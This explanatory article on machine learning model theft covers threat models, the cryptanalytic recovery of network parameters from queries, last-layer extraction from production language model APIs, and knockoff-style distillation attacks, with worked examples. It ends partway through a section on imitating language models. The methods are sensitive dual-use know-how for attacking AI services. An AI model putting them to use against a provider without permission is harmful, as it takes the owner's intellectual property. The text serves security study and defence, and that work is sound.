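# Theft of machine learning models: how models are copied, how ownership is proved, and how the proofs are tested

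## What is stolen when a machine learning model is stolen?

Model theft, or model stealing, is taking a trained machine learning model, or something valuable in it, without the owner's permission. Asokan's 2025 talk, *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, defines it broadly as deriving a model from somebody else's without the owner's consent. This definition covers both an intruder who copies the model's files and a customer who never touches the files but collects enough of the model's answers to train an imitation. The original is called the victim model, and a model alleged to derive from it is called the suspect model.

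### What a model is and what it costs

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It is usually written $h_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or, in a neural network, weights. The architecture specifies how the function combines these parameters, for instance how many layers a network has and of what type. Training is the search for good values of $\theta$. An algorithm runs examples through the function, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. People also have to choose the settings for this search, called training hyperparameters, such as the size of each adjustment. The parameters stay fixed once training ends. Using the finished model on new inputs is called inference.

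A classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, computes one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits. A function called the softmax turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into class probabilities, positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A service can return all three probabilities or just the label "cat". A thief who gets only the label can't tell how close the decision was.

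Large language models work the same way on text, except that their classes are tokens, the words and pieces of words in a fixed vocabulary. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) writes such a model as $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{1:t})$, the probability of each possible next token given the $t$ tokens so far. Many current models also produce a reasoning trace, which the same paper defines as a sequence $(s_1, \dots, s_k, a)$ of intermediate steps followed by the final answer $a$.

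Most of the money spent on a model is spent before it has any customers. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than a hundred papers on model stealing and defences, attributes the expense to gathering examples, labelling them (often with experts), choosing hyperparameters, and computation that may run through many cycles of retraining. A thief who copies the model's files gets the finished model without these expenses. A thief who has only the model's answers must still train a model, but can use those answers as labels instead of paying people to produce them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that language models trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces have matched and at times surpassed that model at a fraction of the cost.

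This kind of training is called distillation. One model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers devised it for compression. A large network labels data with class probabilities, and a small network trains on those probabilities, which carry more information than labels do (in the example above, that this particular cat looks rather like a dog). The procedure itself is legitimate, and Asokan remarks that deriving one model from another may even become a desirable business. It becomes theft, in Asokan's sense, when the teacher's owner has not given permission. To prove theft, an accuser therefore has to show whose outputs the student learned from and that the owner did not permit it.

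### The assets

Oliynyk and colleagues divide attacks by whether the thief is after exact properties of a model or an approximation of its behaviour. Among the exact properties, stealing the parameters gives the thief the most, because anyone who has them and knows the architecture has a model that behaves identically to the original. But a thief can also imitate a model's behaviour with a different architecture, and the copy may then share no parameters with the original. Comparing files will not expose such a copy, which is much of the reason ownership is hard to prove.

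A copy of a model's behaviour can be judged by its accuracy or its fidelity. Accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct, while fidelity is the share that match the victim model's answers, right or wrong. Suppose a victim model and a copy each classify 90 of 100 test images correctly. If their mistakes fall on different images, they disagree on 20 images, so the copy is as accurate as the original but has a fidelity of only 80%. A thief who wants to escape fees or daily query limits needs accuracy. Fidelity matters more to someone who wants a private stand-in for rehearsing attacks on the original. It is also easier to measure, because the copy's answers only have to be compared with the victim model's, and the correct answers need not be known.

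Architecture and hyperparameters have value of their own. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a thief might take a novel architecture to build a better model for another task. As an example of the value of hyperparameters, they reported that Amazon and Microsoft charged more for training when the service searched for good values and kept them secret than when the customer supplied them. Researchers showed that an attacker could work out such a secret value from the trained model, and so get the result of the search without paying for it.

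Training data can leak as well, since models memorise parts of it, and in medicine the data may be patients' records. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) covers the recovery of training examples as well as the copying of behaviour. It also covers the theft of prompts, the plain-language instructions that a business has written to steer a model. A more recent target is reasoning traces, which show a student model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all stopped providing these traces in plain text, in part to protect their intellectual property.

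### The routes

The assets a thief can reach depend on their access to the model. White-box access lets them inspect its parameters and internal computations, while black-box access only lets them send inputs and read outputs. Surveys use "grey box" for anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

Someone who steals a model's files immediately has white-box access to it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who tries to steal the weights from a server rather than distil the model from sampled inputs and outputs. An insider can also leak the files, and anyone able to take apart a phone app can access a model stored inside it.

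The developer of an open model has published its weights, so the wrong is using them or passing them on in breach of the licence. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) describes how a model's ownership can come into doubt once it is public or circulates between platforms. The suspect may hold an exact copy or a slightly altered one, and the dispute is over where it came from.

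The remaining route is to query a service. Companies sell access to models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs and receive answers, usually for a fee per query. In model extraction, an attacker builds a copy of the model from those answers. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) separates attackers who already have data resembling the victim's training set from those who have none and must synthesise their queries, using each round of answers to improve the next round of queries. An attacker with access to the hardware or software that runs the model may also learn about its structure through a side channel, such as timing or power consumption.

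Asokan's countermeasures to outright theft are firewalled hosting, hardware that isolates the running model, and computation on encrypted models. None of them stops an attacker from copying the model by querying it, because the service has to return answers to its customers.

### The 2016 systematisation

Research on these kinds of attack was scattered across several communities when Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) tried to put the security of machine learning into one framework in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) credits them with the first systematisation of the field as it relates to deep learning. The framework centres on a threat model, a description of where a system is open to attack, what the attacker can do and what the attacker wants.

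A machine learning model is one component of a data pipeline. In a self-driving car, for example, a camera records a traffic sign, software converts the image into numbers, the model outputs class probabilities, and the car brakes. An adversary can interfere with data collection, data processing, the model or the output. Training has a pipeline too, and anyone who can tamper with the training examples can shape the resulting model.

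Papernot and colleagues rank adversaries' capabilities from weak to strong. During training, the weakest adversary can only read some of the data, while stronger ones can insert examples, alter existing ones, or change the learning algorithm itself. At inference, the ranking runs from black-box to white-box access. In the black-box case they borrow a term from cryptography and treat the model as an oracle, which the adversary can query at will. They cite a theoretical result that an attacker who knows the model's class can reconstruct it with about as many queries as the owner used training examples. By that estimate, a thief needs about as much data as the owner did but is saved the work of labeling it, because the victim model supplies the labels.

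Attacks on machine learning models can target confidentiality, integrity or availability, the traditional triad of computer security, or privacy. An attack on integrity makes the model give outputs the adversary chooses, and an attack on availability makes it useless or unreachable. Model theft is an attack on confidentiality. Papernot and colleagues hold that a model's parameters must stay secret when the model is intellectual property, as in financial trading. In the 2018 version of *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues added an account of trust among data owners, system providers, consumers and outsiders, which clarifies whose secret is at stake. An owner who cannot trust the customers needs to protect the model from them, while customers' data needs protection if they cannot trust the owner.

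The 2016 paper by Papernot and colleagues discusses model theft only briefly. It describes one extraction method, which recovers a model's parameters by solving equations built from inputs and the probabilities returned for them, and concludes that the approach "does not scale" when the service returns only labels. The 2018 version softened this to "difficult to scale". The conclusion was reasonable for equation solving but too narrow as a guide to the danger, because a thief can copy a model's behaviour without recovering its parameters. Oliynyk and colleagues reported in 2023 that labels alone are sometimes enough to produce a copy with almost identical behaviour. The 2016 paper even contains an attack of this kind, in which the attacker trained a substitute on labels from MetaMind, an online deep learning service, and used it to design inputs that the service misclassified 84% of the time.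 Papernot and colleagues classed this as an attack on integrity because its aim was to cause errors. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) classes the training of such substitutes as extraction in its own right.

The paper does not cover the theft of stored models. It treats how far an intruder can get into the system that hosts a model during training as a traditional access control problem, outside its scope. The 2018 version adds that confidentiality attacks are trivial for a white-box adversary, who already has the parameters. Even then, the hyperparameters can remain secret. Neither version gives an owner a way to prove that a suspect model is a copy. Both discuss "accountability", but they use the word to mean explaining why a model made a given prediction.

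### Preventing, detecting and proving

*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) introduced proof of ownership to this subject. It tests machine learning against ten design principles that the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out in the 1970s. One is open design, the principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Papernot applies it here because a model's inner workings seldom stay secret. An insider may leak the model, somebody may reverse-engineer a device that contains it, or an attacker may extract a substitute and study that.

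Another of the principles, work factor, compares the effort needed to beat a defence with the attacker's resources. Papernot uses it to assess the watermark, a secret signal that an owner puts into a model to recognise stolen copies later. The owner might train the model to give a peculiar response to a trigger that nobody else knows. Technically this is poisoning, the tampering with training that an attacker would use to plant a hidden flaw, but done by the owner. The thief has the advantage of acting second, because the owner must commit to the watermark before releasing the model and the thief can work on the copy afterwards. Papernot judged that removing such planted associations was often easier than inserting them robustly. He also noted that a watermark reveals theft only if the owner can query the systems where a copy may be running.

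Papernot hoped that detecting a thief's queries might make watermarks less necessary, but he did not know whether anyone could distinguish them from a customer's. Seven years later, Asokan judged this "difficult/impossible" when the attacker is powerful but realistic.

Surveys have gradually come to treat proof of ownership as a separate subject. In 2023, Oliynyk and colleagues divided defences into those that try to prevent an attack and those that detect one, and counted watermarks among the latter. Zhao and colleagues treat ownership verification as a third category, alongside prevention and detection. Prevention changes what a service gives away, by adding noise to its answers, limiting queries or withholding reasoning traces, which also burdens honest customers. Detection looks for extraction in the queries while it is happening. Proof comes after the theft and relies on an ownership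 test, a procedure that decides from evidence whether a suspect model derives from a victim model. It protects the owner mainly by making theft risky. Asokan considers current prevention and detection ineffective and puts most of his hope in this kind of deterrence. He adds that a test has to withstand both a suspect who alters the copy to escape it and an accuser who rigs the evidence against an independent developer.

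How well any of these defences works depends on the assumed attacker. Evtimov and colleagues report that defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes, scored well on benchmarks but repeatedly failed against attackers who knew how they worked. The benchmarks had kept the attacker's methods fixed, even though real attackers adapt. An adaptive adversary knows everything about the defence except its secret keys, and designs the attack against it. If the defence is a watermark, the thief knows that the owner trained the model to give odd answers to certain inputs, and knows the published method for choosing such inputs, but does not know which ones the owner chose.

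## How can a model's parameters be worked out from its answers?

Each answer a model returns gives an attacker an equation in which the input and output are known and the model's parameters are unknown. If the model is simple enough, a modest number of answers is enough to solve for all the parameters. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) did this for models on Amazon's prediction service. They had trained the models there themselves to stand in for a victim's.

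### Solving equations

The easiest case is logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias to get the logit $z$, and turns $z$ into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Anyone who sees $p$ can recover the logit as $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

Suppose the secret weights are 2 and −1 and the bias is 0.5, so that $z = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$. The attacker sends three queries:

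| Input | Probability returned | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |

The first logit is the bias, since both features are zero. Subtracting the bias from the second logit gives the first weight, 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. Subtracting it from the third gives the second weight, −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, so the attacker now has all of the model's parameters.

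A model with $d$ features has $d$ weights and one bias, so $d+1$ queries are enough if none is redundant, however much data the owner used for training. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most for the two-class models they tried, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The queries would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time.

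With more than two classes, the softmax mixes all the parameters into each probability. No formula solves the resulting equations directly, so the attacker has to search numerically for parameters that reproduce the answers. For multiclass logistic regression, the search still found perfect copies with about one query per parameter. It was less exact on a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, where 11,125 queries gave a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. In a neural network, the search can settle on parameters that fit the answers well but differ from the original ones. To recover the original parameters, later attackers used the points where the slope of the network's output changes.

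### Where a neuron switches

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, as logistic regression does, and applies an activation function to the result, $z$. The attacks below rely on a common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs $\max(0, z)$. A ReLU neuron is inactive, meaning it outputs 0, when $z$ is negative, and it outputs $z$ unchanged when $z$ is positive.

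A ReLU network's output changes at a constant rate as the input moves, as long as no neuron switches between the two states. The network is therefore piecewise linear, which means its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. Each crease marks the inputs at which some neuron's sum is exactly zero. Cryptographers call these inputs critical points.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a practical attack on networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). For example, a neuron might compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1)$, and the network might multiply its result by 3 before adding it to the output.

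1. The attacker moves along a straight line through the space of inputs and measures the slope of the output at two places, by comparing the answers to nearly identical queries. If the slopes differ, at least one crease lies in between. If there is only one, it lies where the two straight pieces meet, so the attacker can calculate its position and check it with one more query. Say this leads to the point (1, 0).
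2. At that point the attacker measures how much the slope changes across the crease in the direction of each feature. The other neurons do not switch there, so their contributions cancel. The change is 3 × 1 = 3 along the first feature and 3 × 2 = 6 along the second. The attacker does not know the factor 3, but the ratio shows that the second weight is twice the size of the first.
3. These measurements give only the sizes of the weights. Moving along both features at once changes the slope by 3 × (1 + 2) = 9. Had the weights had opposite signs, the change would have been 3, so they must have the same sign. Setting the first weight to 1 gives (1, 2), and because the sum is zero at (1, 0), the bias must be −1.
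4. The attacker still cannot tell this neuron from one with weights (−1, −2) and bias 1, which has the same crease but is active on the other side of it. To decide, the attacker finds two inputs that push this neuron's sum in opposite directions and leave the other neurons alone. The output moves only in the direction that activates the neuron.
5. Once the attacker has the hidden layer, the rest of the network is linear and yields to ordinary equation solving.

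No set of queries can recover the parameters exactly as the owner stored them. A neuron with weights (2, 4), bias −2 and an outgoing factor of 1.5 behaves the same as the one above, and reordering the neurons in a layer does not change the output. The attacker therefore recovers the network up to scaling and ordering, which is enough to make a copy that gives the same answers.

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack on networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They used about 150,000 queries to copy a network with 12,500 parameters, and the copy agreed with the original on all 10,000 test images. For a network with 100,000 parameters, they needed about 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed with the original on two test images. The recovered first-layer weights were correct to 23 bits, or about seven decimal digits.

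They also proved that no attack of this kind can be efficient against every network. A network can return zero everywhere except in one tiny region, and an attacker whose queries all miss that region learns nothing about what happens there. The number of queries needed then grows exponentially with the network's width (the number of neurons in a layer). With 8-bit pixels, a layer of twelve neurons can require billions of queries.

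### Deeper networks

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats the problem as codebreaking. A model thief who can choose the inputs tries to work out the parameters, much as a cryptanalyst who can choose the messages a machine encrypts tries to work out its secret key. Unlike ciphers, neural networks are not designed to withstand this kind of attack. The attack recovers the first layer, "peels" it off by computing its output, and then treats the rest as a smaller network.

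Deeper networks are harder to extract. The attacker does not know which layer a critical point belongs to, so the attack runs the first-layer calculation on all of them. Points from the same first-layer neuron give matching weights, while points from deeper neurons generally do not and can be thrown out. For neurons in later layers, about half the neurons in the preceding layer output zero at any given point, so the weights attached to them have no effect. The attacker therefore has to gather several points for each neuron. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes how these points can expose complementary subsets of the neuron's weights. Errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of one part in a million in the first layer grew to one in ten thousand in the second, which could be enough to ruin the third, so Carlini and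 colleagues added a step that refines each layer before the attack moves to the next.

They extracted a 100,000-parameter MNIST network with one hidden layer in under an hour, using about three million queries. The largest difference between the outputs of the copy and the original was about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. A network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters took about 370,000 queries. The sign in step 4 above was the obstacle to extracting much larger networks. Deeper in a network, the attacker can no longer change one neuron's value at a time, and in general had to try every combination of signs in a layer, which is $2^{256}$ combinations for a layer of 256 neurons.

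*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that avoids this search. It changes the input slightly, in a direction chosen to move one neuron's sum much more than the others'. The neuron passes this change on to the output only if it is active. A single comparison can mislead, so the method combines evidence from about 200 critical points per neuron. It was tested on a network that classified the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection and had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1.2 million parameters. It found all the network's signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of neurons, that is, like a fixed power of it, rather than exponentially.

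Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that this experiment on a 1.2-million-parameter model took the sizes of the weights as already known, and that the existing method for finding them had in practice failed beyond the third hidden layer. The experiment had therefore done only half of what is needed to steal the model. Liu and colleagues found that the method failed because some of the equation systems did not contain enough information to fix the weights, and because points from deeper layers could be mistaken for points from the layer under attack.

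After fixing both problems, they carried out the first polynomial-time attack to recover parameters from queries alone. It worked on networks with eight hidden layers of only eight neurons each. The CIFAR-10 network had about 25,000 parameters, and extracting it took more than 900 million queries and almost 20 hours. The copy was accurate to within 0.04% on roughly three quarters of the input space. On the rest, the output depended on weights the attack had missed, some of which could not be recovered from any critical point. When Liu and colleagues doubled the width to 16 neurons, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

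### When the service returns only a label

If a service returns only a label, such as "cat", and no probabilities, the attacker can't measure slopes. Tramèr and colleagues could still extract simple models this way in 2016, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. For ReLU networks, researchers used the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the label changes. An attacker can find a point on it by taking two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halving the gap between them. In a ReLU network the boundary consists of flat pieces, and it bends where it crosses a neuron's crease. The boundary's tilt on either side of the bend gives information about that neuron's weights.

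*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) introduced the first hard-label attack that yields a functionally equivalent copy, and applied it to networks with up to 100,000 parameters, but the attack's running time grew exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) introduced an attack that runs in polynomial time, and reported extracting nearly a million parameters from a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers.

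This result also needs qualifying. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) notes that for trained networks, the 2024 experiments relied on white-box access to determine the signs. A later demonstration used only labels, but on an artificial network whose weights did not come from training. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) raised a further problem with neurons that are active for every input. Because these neurons never switch, they leave no bend to find, and the attacker has to infer their weights from the next layer.

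Ito and colleagues found that an attacker can work out the signs from the bends already collected. They compare the tilt of the boundary on each side of a bend with the neuron's recovered weights, and the match varies more on the side where the neuron is active. About 50 bends per neuron were enough, whereas the earlier method needed 100 to 1,000, plus extra queries. Their method found the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons in a test that supplied the bends and the other weights without error.

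They then ran the whole attack on trained networks using only labels, which nobody had done before. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so the figure does not measure fidelity on real images.

### The last layer of a language model

Commercial language models are far too large and complicated for these attacks, but their last step is linear. The model condenses the text so far into a hidden state, a list of $h$ numbers, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one number for each token, called a logit. The hidden width, $h$, is much smaller than the vocabulary. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, 4,096 numbers determine 32,000 logits.

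Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited this mismatch. Imagine a model with four tokens and a hidden width of two:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three prompts produce the hidden states (2, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 5). The attacker sees only the logits, which are (2, 1, 3, 1), (1, 3, 4, −2) and (0, 5, 5, −5). The third list is twice the second minus the first. Any further prompt will also give a combination of the first two lists, because the model computes each list from only two hidden numbers.

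A standard calculation called the singular value decomposition detects this automatically. It finds the independent directions in which a set of lists varies and gives each direction a size, its singular value. Here the singular values are about 10.4, 3.5 and 0. Two of them are not zero, so the hidden width is two. In a real model, rounding turns the zeros into very small numbers, so the attacker looks for a sudden drop in the singular values. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values.

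The decomposition also recovers $W$, up to a linear transformation. Doubling the first column of $W$ and halving the first number in every hidden state leaves all the logits unchanged, as does any other invertible mixing of the columns that the hidden states undo. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) explains that a typical model first rescales its hidden states so that they lie on a sphere, which $W$ then stretches into an ellipse. The attacker can narrow down the transformation by fitting that ellipse, which, according to *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), leaves only an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection) undetermined.

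No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. But OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers raise or lower the logits of tokens they chose. By combining the two features, the researchers could reconstruct all the logits. With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the final layers of two of its smaller models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also measured the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for about $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full final layers of those versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so.

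OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish those of gpt-3.5-turbo. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta had discovered the same weakness independently. In the same month, their paper *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) put the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, an estimate that cost less than $1,000 to make. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, both companies changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive.

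In the LLaMA model above, the stolen layer $W$ has about 131 million entries, less than 2% of the parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer. The width is more informative because it often correlates with a model's total size, which developers had stopped publishing.

### What the attacks depend on

The attacks on ReLU networks need conditions that a commercial service rarely offers. The attack that Carlini and colleagues described in 2020 requires that the attacker know the architecture, be able to submit any numbers as input, and receive the complete output. The network must also use ReLU and compute in 64-bit arithmetic. Ito and colleagues have since shown that small networks can be extracted without the complete output, but they kept the other conditions.

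Exact arithmetic matters because the attacker measures slopes by changing an input very slightly and watching how the answer changes. 16-bit numbers hold only about three significant decimal digits, so rounding can erase the change. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026) rules these attacks out for the 16-bit image networks it studies. A service that rounds its answers creates a similar problem for the attacker.

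Researchers are working on the other restrictions. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) targets convolutional networks, the usual type for images, without assuming the attacker knows the architecture.

The last-layer attack tolerates ordinary rounding, and it worked on open models that use 16-bit numbers. It needs a way to obtain many logits for each prompt, so a change to an API can stop it. It recovers only the last layer because everything before that is nonlinear, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go further. The ReLU methods cannot recover the earlier layers either. Text comes in whole tokens, so an attacker cannot change a prompt by a millionth, and language models contain components that those methods do not handle. A thief who wants the rest of a large language model has to imitate its behaviour instead.

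## How can a model's behaviour be copied by training on its answers?

To imitate a model's behaviour, an attacker trains a second model on its answers. Researchers call this second model a substitute, a surrogate, a knockoff or a student. The attack is a loop:

1. Choose some inputs.
2. Send them to the victim model and record the answers.
3. Train the student on all the inputs and answers collected so far.
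4. Choose more inputs in the light of the results, and go back to step 2.

Simpler attacks choose all the inputs at the start and go through the loop once.

### The training objective

Training needs a measure, called the loss, of how far the student's answers are from the victim's. For a service that returns probabilities, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, used the cross-entropy:

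$$L = -\sum_k p_k \ln \hat{p}_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the victim model's probability for class $k$ and $\hat{p}_k$ is the student's. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose that for one picture the victim model gives probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox, while the student gives 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. The loss is 0.91, and it would fall to 0.83 if the student matched the victim exactly.

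If the service returns only the label "cat", the attacker sets the probability of cat to 1 and the others to 0. The loss is then $-\ln 0.80$, or 0.22, and training lowers it by pushing the student's probability for cat towards 1.

In both cases the loss measures agreement with the victim model, so the student also learns the victim's mistakes. This is why accuracy and fidelity need separate measurements. Write $f$ for the victim model, $\hat{f}$ for the copy and $y_i$ for the correct label of test input $x_i$. Over $N$ test inputs,

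$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{f}(x_i) = y_i\big), \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{f}(x_i) = f(x_i)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 if the equation in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Say the victim model classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly and the copy 75. If the copy repeats all 20 of the victim's mistakes and adds five of its own, the two models agree on 95 images. If their mistakes never fall on the same image, they agree on only 55. The copy's accuracy is 75% either way, but its fidelity could be anything from 55% to 95%.

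### Choosing the inputs

There are far too many possible images, even small ones, for an attacker to query the victim model with all of them. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) started with a few real images and used the student model to work out variations on them. They found that student models could not learn from the victim's answers to random noise, which is easy to produce, probably because noise looks nothing like the images the victim was built for.

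After each round of training, they calculated how the student's output for the victim's label would respond to a small change in each pixel. They then moved every pixel a fixed step in the direction that raised that output:

$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \text{sgn}\left(\frac{\partial \hat{f}_y}{\partial x}\right)$$

In this formula, $y$ is the label the victim model gave to $x$, $\hat{f}_y$ is the student's output for that label, $\lambda$ is the size of the step, and sgn keeps only the sign of each slope. The formula places new queries along the directions in which the output varies, since the student needs more examples there. The technique is called Jacobian-based augmentation because the table of slopes is a Jacobian. The collection doubles in every round, so 100 images grow to 6,400 in six rounds.

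The victim in the main test was the MetaMind model, which classified handwritten digits with 95% accuracy. A student that started from 150 real test images improved from 25% to 81% accuracy, and one that started from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad reached 67%. Neither is a good digit classifier, but Papernot and colleagues only wanted to locate the victim's decision boundaries well enough to design inputs that would fool it. The MetaMind model misclassified 79% of the inputs they designed with the trackpad student. The technique is less effective for stealing a useful classifier. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that the technique produces much less accurate copies than other attacks do, and *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that it has worked only on small datasets.

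Orekondy and colleagues built a student that could compete with the victim by sending the victim ordinary photographs from public collections and training the student on its answers. The photographs need not relate to the victim's task. A bird classifier that receives a picture of a sofa still returns a probability for each of its 200 species, and the student can learn from those probabilities. The student also benefited from earlier training on ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs.

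Knockoff Nets tested picking photographs at random and adaptively. The adaptive method groups the photographs by category and draws more often from categories that have earned high rewards. A photograph earns a reward if the victim model is confident about it (a sign that it resembles the victim's training data), if it adds variety to the answers, or if the student's answer still differs from the victim's. The paper also reports making a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for $30.

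The adaptive method is a form of active learning, an older field concerned with training models on as few labelled examples as possible. The learner selects the examples likely to improve it most and sends them to an "oracle", normally a human expert, for labelling. Oliynyk and colleagues explained in their 2023 survey that the victim model serves as the oracle in an extraction attack, and that several attacks use active-learning methods to make fewer queries. The attacker is at a disadvantage, though, because an ordinary active learner selects from examples of the task itself, while the attacker may not know what the task is.

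Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the Knockoff Nets experiment with 100,000 random ImageNet photographs and added two tasks:

| Victim's task | Classes also in ImageNet | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | none | 71.1% | 53.5% |
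| 43 traffic signs | none | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| 10 kinds of animal and vehicle | none | 94.6% | 88.2% |

The traffic-sign copy shows that the attacker's photographs don't have to contain the victim's classes. The attack did worst on the eye-disease model, perhaps because retinal scans look very different from everyday photographs.

These conditions favoured the attacker, because the student had the same architecture as the victim model, both had started from ImageNet training, and the service returned full probabilities. Atli and colleagues found that the copies were worse when the architectures differed, when the service returned only labels, or when the photographs were less varied. The attack worked better when the attacker had images from the same source as the victim's training data. Knockoff Nets is nevertheless still a standard test, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*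 (2026) uses it as one of its two extraction attacks.

An attacker who has no suitable images can train a second network, a generator, to produce them. Two attacks from 2021, MAZE and DFME, set the generator and the student against each other. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into images on which the victim model and the student disagree as much as possible, and the student learns to remove the disagreement:

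$$\min_{\hat{f}} \max_{G} \; \mathbb{E}_z\left[ d\big(f(G(z)), \hat{f}(G(z))\big) \right]$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two answers and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over random inputs to the generator. To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how the victim's answer would change if the image changed slightly. Without access to the victim's parameters, the only way to find out is to send slightly altered images, which uses up queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* puts the cost of these attacks at millions of queries, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets.

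Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, calculated that attacks with budgets of millions of queries use at least 100 queries for every example in the victim's training set. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that comes to five million queries. They doubt that such attacks are a practical threat to models with more complex tasks.

### Imitating language models

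Random inputs worked better for text. In the late 2010s, developers began to build text classifiers by taking BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples of their own task. *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker with a BERT model could copy such a classifier by fine-tuning that model on the classifier's answers to random sequences of words, arranged to suit the task. The copies performed only slightly worse than the originals, and the queries cost a few hundred dollars. The attacker's model had already been trained on language in general, so it only had to learn the task from the answers.

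A chatbot returns text rather than a score for each class. The attacker treats every token of that text as a label and trains the student to predict it from the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it:

$$L = -\sum_t \ln \hat{p}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{1:t})$$

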